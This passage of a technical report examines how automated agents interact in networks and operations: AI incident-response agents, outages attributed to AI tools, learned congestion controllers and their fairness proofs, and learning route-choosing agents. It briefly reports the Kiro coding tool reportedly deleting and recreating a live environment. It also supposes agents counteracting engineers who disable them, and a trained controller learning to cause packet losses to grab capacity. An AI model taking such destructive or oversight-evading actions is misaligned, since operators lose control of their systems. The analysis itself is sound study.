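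Vaccaro recommends monitoring how systems affect each other, including the data each agent was using when it acted. Cisco sells monitoring products, so the advice suits its business, but it would also have helped AWS. A record of how old each plan was when an agent applied it would have exposed the race.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, worries about the repair itself. Hochstein was responding to the entrepreneur Boris Tane, who wants AI agents to handle incidents first and call a person only for something new. Hochstein accepts that this will often work, because a controller must be complex to handle many different situations, and AI agents are complex enough. But people find complex controllers hard to understand, and Hochstein expects models to become harder to predict as they become more capable.

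Hochstein predicts an incident in which agents don't recognise that they can't fix a problem, and make it worse by repeatedly trying. When people step in, they have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, and may have to counteract agents that are still making changes. Hochstein and Tane disagree about whether an agent can tell, before it acts, that it should stop.

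AWS's engineers faced a mild version of this with conventional software. Automatic failover was removing good capacity, and they had to disable it before they could restore service. They knew which function to switch off, and it stayed off. An agent with broad permissions might look for another way to complete the repair, and one such agent would be enough to cause the trouble Hochstein describes.

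### Outages that people have linked to AI

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly traced an outage to AI agents reacting to one another. This is only weak evidence that no such outage has happened, because companies choose what to publish and their explanations are often too short to show how two programs interacted. The conflicts Vaccaro describes would also be hard to recognise from any one agent's log.

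A run of outages in November 2026 prompted speculation about AI agents. Microsoft's email service was down for nearly a day, and a network fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency also had failures within days. Walker (2026) reported for Axios, in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, that the outages were probably unconnected. Complaints to the tracking site Downdetector reached their highest weekly total in a year, but there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

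The stated causes were mostly familiar. Microsoft blamed an old bug, rising traffic and reduced server capacity, while JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the FAA fault involved a router in Arkansas. Microsoft also said that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents", according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the monitoring company Honeycomb, told Axios that these were a decades-old kind of cascading failure.

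AI may still have contributed indirectly. AI tools have found so many security flaws that organisations must install repairs faster than before, with less time to test them. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such repairs. Faster repairs could make outages more common even in systems that no AI agent works on.

The most direct dispute over an agent's role concerns a December 2025 outage at Amazon, whose engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool, change a live system. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed an engineer's misconfigured access controls and said that the outage had affected only a cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. Both accounts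 can be true, since the permissions allowed the deletion and the agent chose it. Neither mentions a second agent. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) counts at least two such outages.

Internal documents about Amazon's shopping site had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before a meeting in March 2026, according to press reports cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon replied that only one recent incident had involved AI tools and that AI had not caused it. Even if the original documents were right, the problem was code that people had written with AI's help, not agents adjusting a running system.

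AI agents have added traffic at GitHub, which hosts software projects. In its availability report for May, GitHub (2026) attributed its rapid growth largely to AI-assisted and agentic work. Monthly code changes saved there rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion by August, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026). On 17 August, traffic reached a new peak and a component failed to expand with it. Programs that received errors kept retrying, which added traffic during the recovery, and the outage lasted nearly eight hours.

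GitHub's August availability report (2026) describes similar trouble on two other days. On 6 August, a bug gave the machines that run customers' jobs work that was no longer valid. Their repeated retries created a self-reinforcing backlog. On 26 August, a burst of events overloaded a database that had no automatic limit on incoming work. Engineers set limits by hand, at first slightly too high to protect the database, and later had to raise them gradually to avoid a second overload. GitHub has since planned an automatic limit for that database and begun to cap retries between its services.

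## Congestion controllers trained by machine learning

Congestion control allows an unusually direct comparison between hand-written and learned controllers, because a trained sender does the same job as Jacobson's TCP, over the same links and with the same feedback.

A congestion controller trained by machine learning sends data for a short interval, records how much arrived, how much was lost and whether the delay rose, and then picks a new sending rate or window. Its designers write only the score, called a utility or reward, which rises with throughput and falls with delay and loss. An algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well, either while the sender is carrying real data or beforehand in a simulator.

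### Vivace, 2018: learning while sending

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, took the first approach. Each Vivace sender tries to raise this utility:

*u* = *x*⁰·⁹ − 900 × *x* × *G* − 11.35 × *x* × *L*

Here *x* is the sending rate, *G* is how fast the round-trip time is growing, and *L* is the share of packets lost. The sender transmits at 5 per cent above its current rate for one round trip and 5 per cent below it for another, then compares the two utilities. It moves its rate in the direction that gave the higher utility, by more if the difference was large. A limit holds the first changes to 5 per cent and rises if the sender keeps reaching it.

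Dong and colleagues proved that when any number of Vivace senders share a bottleneck link, their rates converge to a single equilibrium in which all are equal. The shape of the utility function rules out an unequal equilibrium. Because *x*⁰·⁹ rises more slowly as *x* grows, an extra megabit per second adds more to a slow sender's utility than to a fast one's. The penalty for any rise in delay or loss is also larger for the fast sender, because it is proportional to the sender's rate. A slow and a fast sender therefore can't both be at their best rate while they share a queue. The proof of convergence relies on known results about games with such utilities.

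The theorem has several conditions:

- The exponent on *x* must lie between 0 and 1.
- All the traffic must pass through one queue, which serves packets in order of arrival.
- Every sender must run Vivace with the same utility function. A companion theorem covers a version that penalises only loss and lets the penalties differ. Senders with penalties of 4 and 4/3, for example, settle at a quarter and three-quarters of the link.
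- The senders must follow an idealised search whose steps start large and shrink towards zero. Real Vivace starts with small steps and never stops testing, because a sender whose steps had shrunk to nothing could not react to a change in the network.

Equal rates don't guarantee a short queue. To guarantee one, the delay penalty must be at least 0.9 × *n*¹·¹ × *C*⁻⁰·¹, where *n* is the number of senders and *C* is the link's capacity in megabits per second. The designers chose 900 because it covers 1,000 senders on a link of 1,000 Mb/s. As in the two-server example, somebody has to guess how many agents there will be. In Vivace's predecessor, *PCC* (2014), even the proof of fairness depended on the number of senders. The proof required a constant to be at least 100 and at least 2.2 × (*n* − 1), so a value of 100 covered at most 46 senders.

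In the designers' tests, four Vivace flows divided a 100 Mb/s link evenly and more steadily than BBR or CUBIC flows did. But *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (Liao, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of three flows over a path with a 120-millisecond round trip, in which the flows ended before they had reached equal rates. Larger first steps solved this problem, but on a 12-millisecond path they made the rates so unstable that they hardly converged. The theorem guarantees which rates the flows eventually reach, but engineers still had to choose the step size, and no single choice suited both paths.

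### Aurora, 2019: a policy trained alone

Vivace's search procedure is code that an engineer can read. Aurora replaces it with a neural network, which Jay, Rotman and colleagues trained in a simulator and then left unchanged (*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, 2019).

Aurora observes three numbers for each recent interval: how fast the delay is changing, the ratio of the delay to the lowest seen so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. From these the network computes an output *a*. If *a* is positive, the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025*a*, and if it is negative, the sender divides by 1 − 0.025*a*. An output between −1 and 1 thus changes the rate by at most 2.5 per cent per interval. The reward during training was

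10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction. On a link that carries 500 packets a second, giving up a tenth of the capacity costs the sender 500 points. An extra tenth of a second of delay costs only 100, and so does losing 5 per cent of the packets.

The simulator contained a single sender, on links of 1.2 to 6 Mb/s, but Aurora used almost all the capacity of links from 1 to 128 Mb/s when it had them to itself. Jay and colleagues proved nothing about links shared by several senders and listed fairness as an open problem. They also warned that a policy trained alongside TCP might learn to cause packet losses on purpose to make TCP give up capacity.

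Later tests confirmed the concern about fairness. On an 80 Mb/s link with a large queue, Liao and colleagues found that an Aurora flow left no bandwidth for other flows. The limit of 2.5 per cent per interval didn't prevent this, because it restrains sudden swings, not the share a flow eventually takes. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) describes an attempt to train two Aurora flows together in a simulated data centre. The flows never reached a stable equilibrium, probably in part because each had to learn while the other was changing.

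A recent course project had a milder result. Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, retrained Aurora and measured how two flows shared a link, using Jain's fairness index:

*J* = (sum of the rates)² / (*n* × sum of the squared rates)

The index is 1 for equal rates. For two flows, it is 0.9 if one is twice as fast as the other and 0.5 if one gets all the bandwidth. Their flows averaged 0.90. Mbrice and Liu think their version backs off readily because it trained with up to 5 per cent random loss, but the original Aurora trained with the same range of loss. The links may matter more, since Liao and colleagues' link was 13 times as fast as any in Aurora's training, whereas Mbrice and Liu's two flows together carried only about 3.5 Mb/s.

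Mbrice and Liu also tried to make Aurora fairer by subtracting points whenever a flow exceeded its estimated fair share. They tested each modified flow against an unmodified one:

| Weight of the fairness penalty | Average fairness index |
|---|---|
| Two unmodified flows | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.64 |

None of the modified versions matched the two unmodified flows. At the highest weight, the modified flow took about eight times as much capacity as its neighbour. Mbrice and Liu suspect that it had learned to take capacity at the start, when it was alone and incurred no penalty. They trained each version only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

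Unmodified Aurora was 9.5 times as fast as a CUBIC flow sharing its link. This ratio overstates the harm to CUBIC, which was slow on these links even when alone and lost an average of 24 per cent of that speed when sharing with Aurora.

### Orca: a written controller with a learned correction

Orca adds a neural network to CUBIC. CUBIC adjusts the window at every acknowledgement. At longer intervals, the network multiplies CUBIC's window by 2²ᵃ, where the network's output *a* lies between −1 and 1. The result is always between a quarter of CUBIC's window and four times its size, however the network was trained.

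This guarantee covers one correction to one flow. If CUBIC suggests the same window for two flows, the neural network can still make one 16 times as large as the other. It can also correct a flow's window in the same direction repeatedly. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) records a case in which CUBIC suggested windows above 100 packets to fill a nearly idle link, but the neural network kept reducing them to below 50. In another test, errors of at most 5 per cent in the measured delay made Orca leave much of the link unused.

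Liao and colleagues argue that Orca's neural network, which corrects CUBIC's sending rate, can suppress the cut that CUBIC makes after a lost packet. Orca may therefore lose CUBIC's tendency to give flows equal shares of bandwidth.

### Astraea: training several flows together

Liao and colleagues trained their own controller, Astraea, in a simulated network with two to five flows at a time. All the flows used the same policy and received the same reward, which was based on the link's total throughput, delay and loss, with penalties for differences between the flows' speeds and for variation in each flow's speed over time. The training program had access to data from every flow, but after training each sender uses only its own measurements.

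The researchers started three flows 40 seconds apart on a 100 Mb/s link with a 30-millisecond round trip. Astraea's average fairness index was 0.991, which for two flows would mean a split of about 55 to 45. They also measured how long flows took to come within 10 per cent of their fair share after another flow joined or left:

| Controller | Average time to converge |
|---|---|
| Astraea | 0.41 seconds |
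| Orca | 1.50 seconds |
| Vivace | 3.44 seconds |

Astraea also stayed fair with far more flows than it had trained with, including tests with up to 1,000.

To find out why, Liao and colleagues plotted the network's output for flows of different speeds. A slow Astraea flow stops speeding up at a higher delay than a fast one does. Flows in the same queue have the same delay, so at some delays the slow flows still speed up while the fast ones slow down, until all have the same speed. The researchers infer that Astraea should be fair with any number of flows, as long as this pattern holds at every speed found on the internet.

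That explanation is reasonable, but it isn't a proof. The plot covers one round-trip time and one setting for the highest speed observed. Even if the ordering held everywhere, the flows could overshoot the equal split and oscillate around it. The argument also holds only if all flows measure the same queueing delay. Arun and colleagues' starvation theorem applies to both written and learned rules, so a deterministic policy that holds its delay nearly constant could starve a flow whose measurements are slightly inaccurate.

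### The controllers on the same links

Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, tested the published versions of these controllers under the same conditions, using 6,270 flows. They left out Aurora, which had done badly against other flows in their earlier work, and added Sage, a policy trained on recordings of existing algorithms such as CUBIC. In the main tests, two flows shared a 100 Mb/s link with a queue that could hold either a fifth as much data as the path or four times as much.

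| | Two flows with the same controller | Against CUBIC, small queue | Against CUBIC, large queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | often unfair | takes nearly everything | usually gets less |
| Sage | mostly fair | usually takes more, but varies widely | gives up most of the link |
| Astraea | fair for round trips up to 140 ms | close to fair | gives up nearly everything above 60 ms |
| Vivace | fair | gets less | gets less |
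| BBRv3 | fair, except with a large queue | takes most of the link | closer to fair on long paths |

Aurora's aggressiveness is therefore not typical of trained controllers. Astraea has the opposite problem when it shares a large queue with CUBIC. CUBIC fills the queue, which increases the delay, and Astraea slows down because it was trained to keep delay low. BBRv3, which follows hand-written rules, was among the controllers that harmed CUBIC's traffic most when the queue was small.

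The order in which flows start can matter as much as the choice of controller. When the queue could hold as much data as the path, Orca shared fairly with a CUBIC flow that was already running but dominated one that arrived later. Mazilu and colleagues attribute this to Orca being unable to measure the true capacity or the delay of an empty path when the link was already occupied. With the large queue, an Orca flow that started first repeatedly moved towards an equal split with CUBIC and away again.

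The controllers also performed worse in conditions they had not been trained on. Astraea was trained on round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds, and two Astraea flows shared bandwidth less fairly at 160 to 200 milliseconds, as well as at link speeds outside the training range. Sage was not trained with very small queues, and its results with them varied greatly between runs.

Liao and colleagues had reported an index above 0.95 even on paths with 200-millisecond round trips. Part of the disagreement may come from the test network. Mazilu and colleagues found that Astraea's published code switches on fair queuing, which makes the link itself divide capacity evenly. It is unclear whether Liao and colleagues used that setting for their published results. Without fair queuing, Astraea was still the fairest of the tested controllers when two flows had different round-trip times.

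In tests of Vivace, flows with equal round-trip times shared the link fairly, as its theorem predicts. Sharing was unfair in two cases outside the theorem. When round-trip times differed, the flow with the shorter one dominated, probably because it completed more search steps in the same time. On a route with three bottlenecks, the flow that crossed all of them got less bandwidth than the flows that crossed only one.

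### Certificates for a single decision

Orca's fixed bound is wide enough to allow bad decisions, so Yang and colleagues tried to train a version that provably avoids some of them. They first called their system C3 and later renamed it Canopy. It trains Orca's network to satisfy one of two properties:

- **Performance.** If the queueing delay has been high over the last few steps, the sender must not enlarge its window. If the delay has been low, it must not shrink it.
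- **Robustness.** An error of up to 5 per cent in the measured delay must not change the chosen window by more than 1 per cent.

A verification program checks the property at each step of training. It divides the relevant range of delays into slices and keeps the other measurements at their current values. For each slice, it calculates an interval that contains every window the network could choose. If all the intervals satisfy the property, the program has proved it for that step. Otherwise, it calculates how much of each interval complies and adds this to the network's reward.

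After training, Yang and colleagues ran the same check on 22 test traces, recordings or simulations of how a link's capacity changes. The figures are averages for different groups of traces:

| Property | Share of steps with a complete proof |
|---|---|
| Performance, high delay | 50 to 66% |
| Performance, low delay | 62 to 71% |
| Robustness | 44 to 70% |

Ordinary Orca did much worse, with a complete robustness proof at fewer than 5 per cent of steps. The performance training also cut the longest queueing delays in practice, by up to 78 per cent. *CCLab* (2026), which describes methods for testing congestion controllers, credits Canopy with "robustness and performance guarantees". In the 2024 measurements, those guarantees applied to individual window decisions by one sender and covered roughly half to two-thirds of them.

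In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained version of Aurora could wrongly switch from speeding up to slowing down, or the reverse, because of a small change in its measurements. Three verification programs proved that this could not happen within 70 per cent of each input's range. Over the full range, one program found violations of all three properties tested, and the other two ran out of time.

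The proofs cover 70 per cent of the range of each of this Aurora's nine inputs, which is only about 4 per cent of the possible combinations by volume (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). Real traffic may stay within that part most of the time, though a network in trouble is more likely to leave it.

In the same study, a trained controller that allocates capacity on a mobile network raised one allocation from 3 units to 29, out of a maximum of about 30, when its inputs changed by 0.001. An estimate of the controller's gain based on ordinary traffic would have been badly wrong in that case.

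### From one controller to a population

A proof that covers every decision of a single sender would not show how several senders behave together. Canopy's performance property allows a sender to always leave its window unchanged, so two flows that hold 90 and 10 per cent of a link and never change their windows would satisfy it. A group of flows that all quadruple their windows when delay is low and quarter them when it is high would also satisfy it, though their total could swing forever between half and twice the link's capacity.

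The robustness property comes closer to what a population of senders needs, because it limits gain. If every sender satisfied it at every step, a 5 per cent error in the measured delay could change the total of their windows by at most 1 per cent, however many senders there were. Jacobson's halving also works without a count of the senders. But the property does not limit how unequal the windows are, and Canopy's network provably satisfies it only part of the time.

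To certify that a population of senders is stable, an engineer has to analyse the feedback loop through the shared link, in which each sender's decision changes the queue and the queue affects what every sender measures next. Dong and colleagues could do this for Vivace because they chose a utility function whose shape made the analysis tractable and assumed that every sender used it. Training a neural network does not guarantee that its response will have such a shape.

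Astraea suggests a possible way to connect the two kinds of proof. Its fairness seems to depend on a single policy always producing less growth for a faster flow at the same delay. Zangooei and colleagues' method compares a policy's outputs for pairs of related inputs, so it might be able to check this property. A successful check would rule out unequal equilibria among identical Astraea flows with the same measurements. Proving that the flows converge would require a further argument about gain and delay. Neither result would cover CUBIC flows on the same link.

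### Controllers from language models

Researchers have begun to use language models for congestion control in two ways. One is to have the model write the algorithm. In *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (2025), four models each produced 3,000 candidate versions of BBR. The researchers took the versions that compiled and scored them in 408 emulated network conditions, including broadband, satellite and mobile links. The highest-scoring candidate is ordinary code, so engineers can study it with the methods they already use for BBR.

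The other way is to let the language model make decisions while data is flowing. *CCA Reimagined* (Qin, Wang and Shangguan, 2026) reports up to 50 per cent less delay than with traditional algorithms, with a throughput loss that could be under 0.3 per cent. This approach leaves no short rule to analyse. Zangooei and colleagues' verification programs already struggled with networks of a few hundred artificial neurons, and a language model is far larger.

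Generated code makes the control rule readable again, but companies may not all use the same rule. If each company has a model tune BBR for its own network and its own score, the internet could end up with many private variants, each tested mainly on how well it serves its owner. Vivace's proof of equal shares would not apply to such a mixture, even if every variant had its own certificate.

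## Learning agents that choose among shared routes

Agents can learn which route to take as well as how fast to send, but a route is quick only while few others use it. Game theorists have studied this situation for decades as congestion games, so their theorems can be compared with the results of recent experiments with learned agents.

### Why taking turns works

In a congestion game, each agent picks a set of resources, such as the links that make up a route. The cost of each resource depends only on how many agents use it, and an agent's cost is the sum of the costs of the resources it picks. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can lower its cost by changing its choice while the others keep theirs.

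The economist Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every such game has a Nash equilibrium. The proof uses a potential function, a single number that describes the whole system. For a resource with *n* users, where *c*(*k*) is the cost to each user when there are *k* of them, add up

*c*(1) + *c*(2) + … + *c*(*n*)

The potential is the total of these sums over all resources. When an agent leaves a resource, that resource's sum loses its last term, which equals the agent's cost there. When the agent joins another resource, that resource's sum gains a term equal to the agent's new cost. The potential therefore changes by the same amount as the agent's own cost.

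Suppose four agents share two links, and each link's cost equals the number of agents on it. All four start on link A and move one at a time:

| Agents on A / B | Mover's cost, before and after | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | | 10 |
| 3 / 1 | 4, then 1 | 7 |
| 2 / 2 | 3, then 2 | 6 |

A further move would raise the mover's cost from 2 to 3, so the agents stop. Agents eventually stop in any congestion game with a finite number of agents and routes. Every improving move lowers the potential, so the agents can never return to an earlier state and must eventually run out of improving moves. BAD GADGET, the ring of three networks that never settles, can't have such a potential because it has no equilibrium. Its networks choose routes by private rankings rather than by costs that depend on load.

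The argument fails when agents move together. If all four agents on link A expect a load of 1 on link B and switch at the same moment, they each still face a load of 4, and the potential is still 10. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) describes the smallest case, in which two agents on the same link switch together forever.

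Even an equilibrium can be wasteful. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) studies 18 language-model agents on a road network where an extra road can make the equilibrium slower for everyone, an effect called Braess's paradox. According to *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019), total travel time at equilibrium is at most a third more than in the best possible arrangement if the travel time on each road is proportional to its load and each agent is a tiny part of the traffic. This limit applies only if the agents reach the equilibrium.

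### Two links and a learning rule

Most learning agents shift gradually toward a better route. One widely used rule, multiplicative weights, gives each route a probability. After every round, the agent multiplies each probability by (1 − *ε*) raised to the power of that route's cost, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The learning rate *ε* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher rate makes the agent abandon high-cost routes faster.

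Suppose a large population uses this rule on two identical links, each with a cost proportional to its load. If *x* is the share of traffic on link 1, then in every round

ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)) changes by −*a*(2*x* − 1)

Here *a* is the cost of a link that carries all the traffic, multiplied by ln(1/(1 − *ε*)). It plays the part of the gain, and it rises with both the learning rate and the total traffic. The table shows the percentage of traffic on link 1, starting from 80:

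| Round | *a* = 2 | *a* = 3 | *a* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 55 | 93 |
| 3 | 50 | 48 | 7 |
| 4 | 50 | 51 | 93 |

To find where the behaviour changes, suppose the share is a small distance *d* above one half. The logarithm is then about 4*d*, and the rule subtracts 2*ad* from it, so the new distance is

*d* × (1 − *a*/2)

This has the same form as the factor 1 − 2*gn* for the two servers. Between 2 and 4, the traffic overshoots by less each time. Above 4, small deviations grow.

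Chotibut and colleagues proved that if *a* is at most 4, the traffic reaches the even split from any start with some traffic on both links. Above 4, from almost every start, the traffic ends up alternating permanently between two mirror-image splits. Palaiopanos and colleagues had already found this alternation with only two agents, who started with the same probabilities as each other. In their example, which corresponds to *a* = 5, the probability of choosing link 1 alternates between about 86 and 14 per cent.

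The two-agent example needed a learning rate above 0.9999, which no sensible designer would choose. Chotibut and colleagues showed that a large population doesn't need such a high rate. Because *a* includes the total traffic, any fixed learning rate, however small, becomes unstable once enough traffic uses the links. A system can therefore run smoothly for years and then begin to swing because its traffic has grown, even if nobody has changed the agents.

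At *a* = 6, the swing raises the average cost per agent to about 74 per cent above its level at the even split. As *a* grows, almost all the traffic changes links in every round, and the average cost approaches twice the optimum, which is the highest average possible on these links.

### Chaos, and averages that hide it

If the links differ, the equilibrium puts a share *b* on link 1 that is not one half. Take *a* to be the average of the values for the two links. The equilibrium then becomes unstable when *a* exceeds

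1 / (*b*(1 − *b*))

For a 70–30 split this threshold is about 4.8, slightly higher than the 4 for identical links, but the behaviour above it is more complicated. As *a* rises, the traffic first repeats every two rounds, then every four. For large enough *a*, there are cycles of every length, as well as chaos. Chaos here means that there is an infinite set of starting points such that runs from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate.

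Palaiopanos and colleagues proved this for an example with two agents and an equilibrium at 75 per cent. If each agent starts with a 40 per cent probability of choosing link 1, that probability falls to 24 per cent after three rounds. If each starts at 50 per cent, it rises to over 99 per cent. Some starting probability between 40 and 50 per cent must therefore return to its original value after three rounds. Li and Yorke proved that any rule of this kind with a three-round cycle also has cycles of every other length and chaotic starting points. Their theorem does not show that chaotic starting points are common, but an engineer still couldn't count on forecasting such a system from an approximate reading of its present state.

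Chotibut and colleagues proved that the average share over many rounds always approaches the equilibrium, even when the traffic swings or behaves chaotically. With identical links, each round subtracts *a*(2*x* − 1) from the logarithm, which stays within fixed limits. The sum of the (2*x* − 1) terms must therefore stay limited too, so their average approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, and the average of *x* approaches 1/2.

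An operator who monitored only average load would see a 50–50 split while each link was overloaded in turn. The agents' attempts to improve would also leave them worse off. At *a* = 6, an agent that always stayed on link 1 would incur, on average, 50 per cent of the cost of a completely full link, while the learning agents incur 87 per cent.

The usual remedy is to reduce the learning rate over time. Chotibut and colleagues warn that with many agents, the unstable period can still last arbitrarily long. The unstable period never ends if traffic grows fast enough to offset the falling learning rate.

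Palaiopanos and colleagues found a neater fix, in which agents multiply each probability by 1 − *ε* × cost instead of using the cost as an exponent. The expected potential then falls in every round until the probabilities stop changing, even though all the agents learn at once and each may have its own learning rate. The agents reach a Nash equilibrium if each starts with some probability on every route and the rule's resting points are separate from one another.

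The two versions of the rule are almost identical for small costs, but only the linear version requires 1 − *ε* × cost to stay positive at the highest cost an agent could face. On the two links, that cost grows with the total traffic, so each agent needs to know an upper limit on the traffic that might share its link. It also needs to know the expected cost of routes it did not take.

### Agents that move at their own times

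In all these results, the agents act in regular rounds. Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, examined agents with no common clock. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Each agent chooses from a finite set of actions and reacts only to a limited number of recent states.
- Each agent ignores its own past and present actions and looks only at what the others do.
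- The system has at least two states in which it can come to rest.

Under these conditions, at least one combination of starting point and order of moves will keep the system from ever settling. This can happen even if no agent fails or stops taking turns and each sees the others' latest actions immediately. A simple example is DISAGREE, in which two networks each prefer to route through the other.

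In the proof, a state is committed if the system ends up at the same resting state from it whatever the order of moves. Suppose every starting state were committed, some to an outcome P and others to an outcome Q. A start that leads to P can be turned into one that leads to Q by changing one agent's action at a time. The outcome must change at some step, so there are two states that differ only in one agent's action but lead to different outcomes. If that agent moves first in both, it makes the same choice each time, because its choice depends only on the other agents' actions, which are the same in both states. The two states are then identical and cannot lead to different outcomes, so some starting state must be uncommitted.

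A longer version of this argument shows that from any uncommitted state, some sequence of moves gives any chosen agent a turn and still leaves the system uncommitted. With unlucky timing, this can repeat for each agent in rotation forever. Such a run never reaches a committed state, so the system is not guaranteed to settle.

The restrictions on what agents remember are essential. An agent that repeats its own last action has several resting states and never leaves the one it is in. Unlimited memory can also help agents settle. Suppose agent 2 copies agent 1, while agent 1 chooses Y if it has ever seen agent 2 change from X to Y, and chooses X otherwise. Both X and Y are possible resting states, and the pair always reaches one of them.

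The theorem covers BGP networks with several stable outcomes. Jaggard and colleagues show that it also covers newer designs, including Neighbor-Specific BGP. That design can stabilize BAD GADGET, but it can't guarantee that routing will settle where several outcomes are stable.

The application to congestion control concerns how routers divide each link's capacity among the flows that reach it. Suppose they follow a fixed policy and every sender transmits at a constant rate. How much of a flow gets through one link affects what arrives at the next. If more than one division of capacity is stable, the flows can still fluctuate forever.

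The theorem concerns the worst possible timing and gives no estimate of how likely that timing is. *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (Jaggard, Schapira and Wright, 2011) contains an earlier version of the theorem that covers agents whose reactions are partly random, so random choice does not remove the risk.

Many learned agents fall outside the theorem because they take their own past into account. Under multiplicative weights, for example, an agent's new probabilities depend on its old ones, so the swing at *a* = 6 comes from excessive gain rather than unlucky timing. Jaggard, Schapira and Wright also found that, even without a common clock, some learning rules converge if they minimise regret, which is how much worse an agent does than if it had always used the best single option.

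Checking a particular system in advance may be impractical. Jaggard and colleagues proved that if *n* agents each have two possible actions and a rule known only to the agent's owner, the owners may have to exchange an amount of information proportional to 2ⁿ, which doubles with each added agent. This is also a worst-case result, and systems with a helpful structure, such as congestion games whose agents take turns, can be much easier to check.

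### Vehicles that learn which road to take

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman et al., 2025) simulated 22 drivers who travelled between the same two points every day and chose between a short road without priority and a longer one with priority. The system had two equilibria, one in which everyone took the short road and trips averaged 53.1 seconds, and one in which everyone took the longer road and trips averaged 65.9 seconds.

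The researchers started with all the drivers on the short road and replaced one with a vehicle that used reinforcement learning. Whichever algorithm it used, the vehicle soon did what the human driver had done. They then replaced ten drivers at once and tried seven algorithms. Training lasted thousands of simulated days, or more than 20 years of commuting.

| | Average trip (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 22 human drivers | 53.1 |
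| Ten vehicles using MAPPO | 54.0 |
| Ten vehicles using IPPO | 57.4 |
| Ten vehicles using one of the other five algorithms | 67.0 to 71.8 |

With each of the other five algorithms, the vehicles kept choosing almost at random, and the average trip was slower than in the worse equilibrium. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learning vehicles.

MAPPO and IPPO both settled. Both are designed to limit how much each update changes the policy. This resembles a rate-of-change limit and may explain their success, but the experiment did not test this feature on its own. Psarou and colleagues suggest other reasons for the failures, including that two of the algorithms are designed for agents with a common goal.

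Rosenthal's proof does not cover this road layout. Cars on the short road must give way to those on the long one, so travel time on one road depends on traffic on the other. The layout also makes the result fragile. In a further test where the simulated human drivers sometimes changed roads too, MAPPO and IPPO still settled, but the system moved toward the slower equilibrium and the average trip took more than 70 seconds.

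The effects were much smaller on larger maps. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt, each with four possible routes. After 300 simulated days of human driving, 40 per cent of the vehicles began to learn. They trained for 10,000 days while the human drivers kept their existing habits.

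Some vehicles learned only to shorten their own trips. Others also lost points for their marginal cost, the extra time that a vehicle's presence adds to everyone else's trips. To measure it, the researchers reran the whole day without that vehicle. The table compares travel times after training with those before the learning vehicles arrived:

| Reward | Human drivers | Learning vehicles | Everyone |
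|---|---|---|---|
| Own time only | 1.7% slower | 3.7% faster | 0.5% faster |
| Own time plus one-tenth of marginal cost | 1.1% slower | 3.8% faster | 0.9% faster |

The tiny gain for the learning vehicles is well within the variation between runs, but the benefit to human drivers is clearer. The researchers measured both over 100 days after learning stopped, so the results do not show whether routes would have stayed stable if the vehicles had kept adapting.

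Doubling the weight of the social component cancelled the gain for the system as a whole. In Provins, a French town that the researchers also simulated, counting the full marginal cost led to longer overall travel times than a small weight did. These results are surprising given Rosenthal's argument. If a vehicle counts its marginal cost in full, any change of route alters its reward by exactly as much as it alters everyone's total travel time. The total is then a potential function, and vehicles that improved one at a time would steadily reduce it. But the simulated vehicles learned simultaneously, and a suitable potential function evidently does not ensure that such vehicles will find a good state.

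The social reward also creates an incentive problem. When only the 10 per cent of learning vehicles with the most influence on traffic received it, their trips became 0.2 per cent slower, while the selfish vehicles' trips became 4.2 per cent faster. The two groups' different routes may account for part of the gap, but an owner of one of the influential vehicles would still have a reason to switch the social component off.

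### Language models on two roads

Language models have sometimes settled into stable route choices without any special training. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents chose between two roads for 20 days. On the first day they all took the road that was faster when empty. Some then tried the other road while others stuck to their habit, and the number of agents on each road soon stabilised, with equal travel times on both. The agents' reluctance to switch kept the collective gain low.

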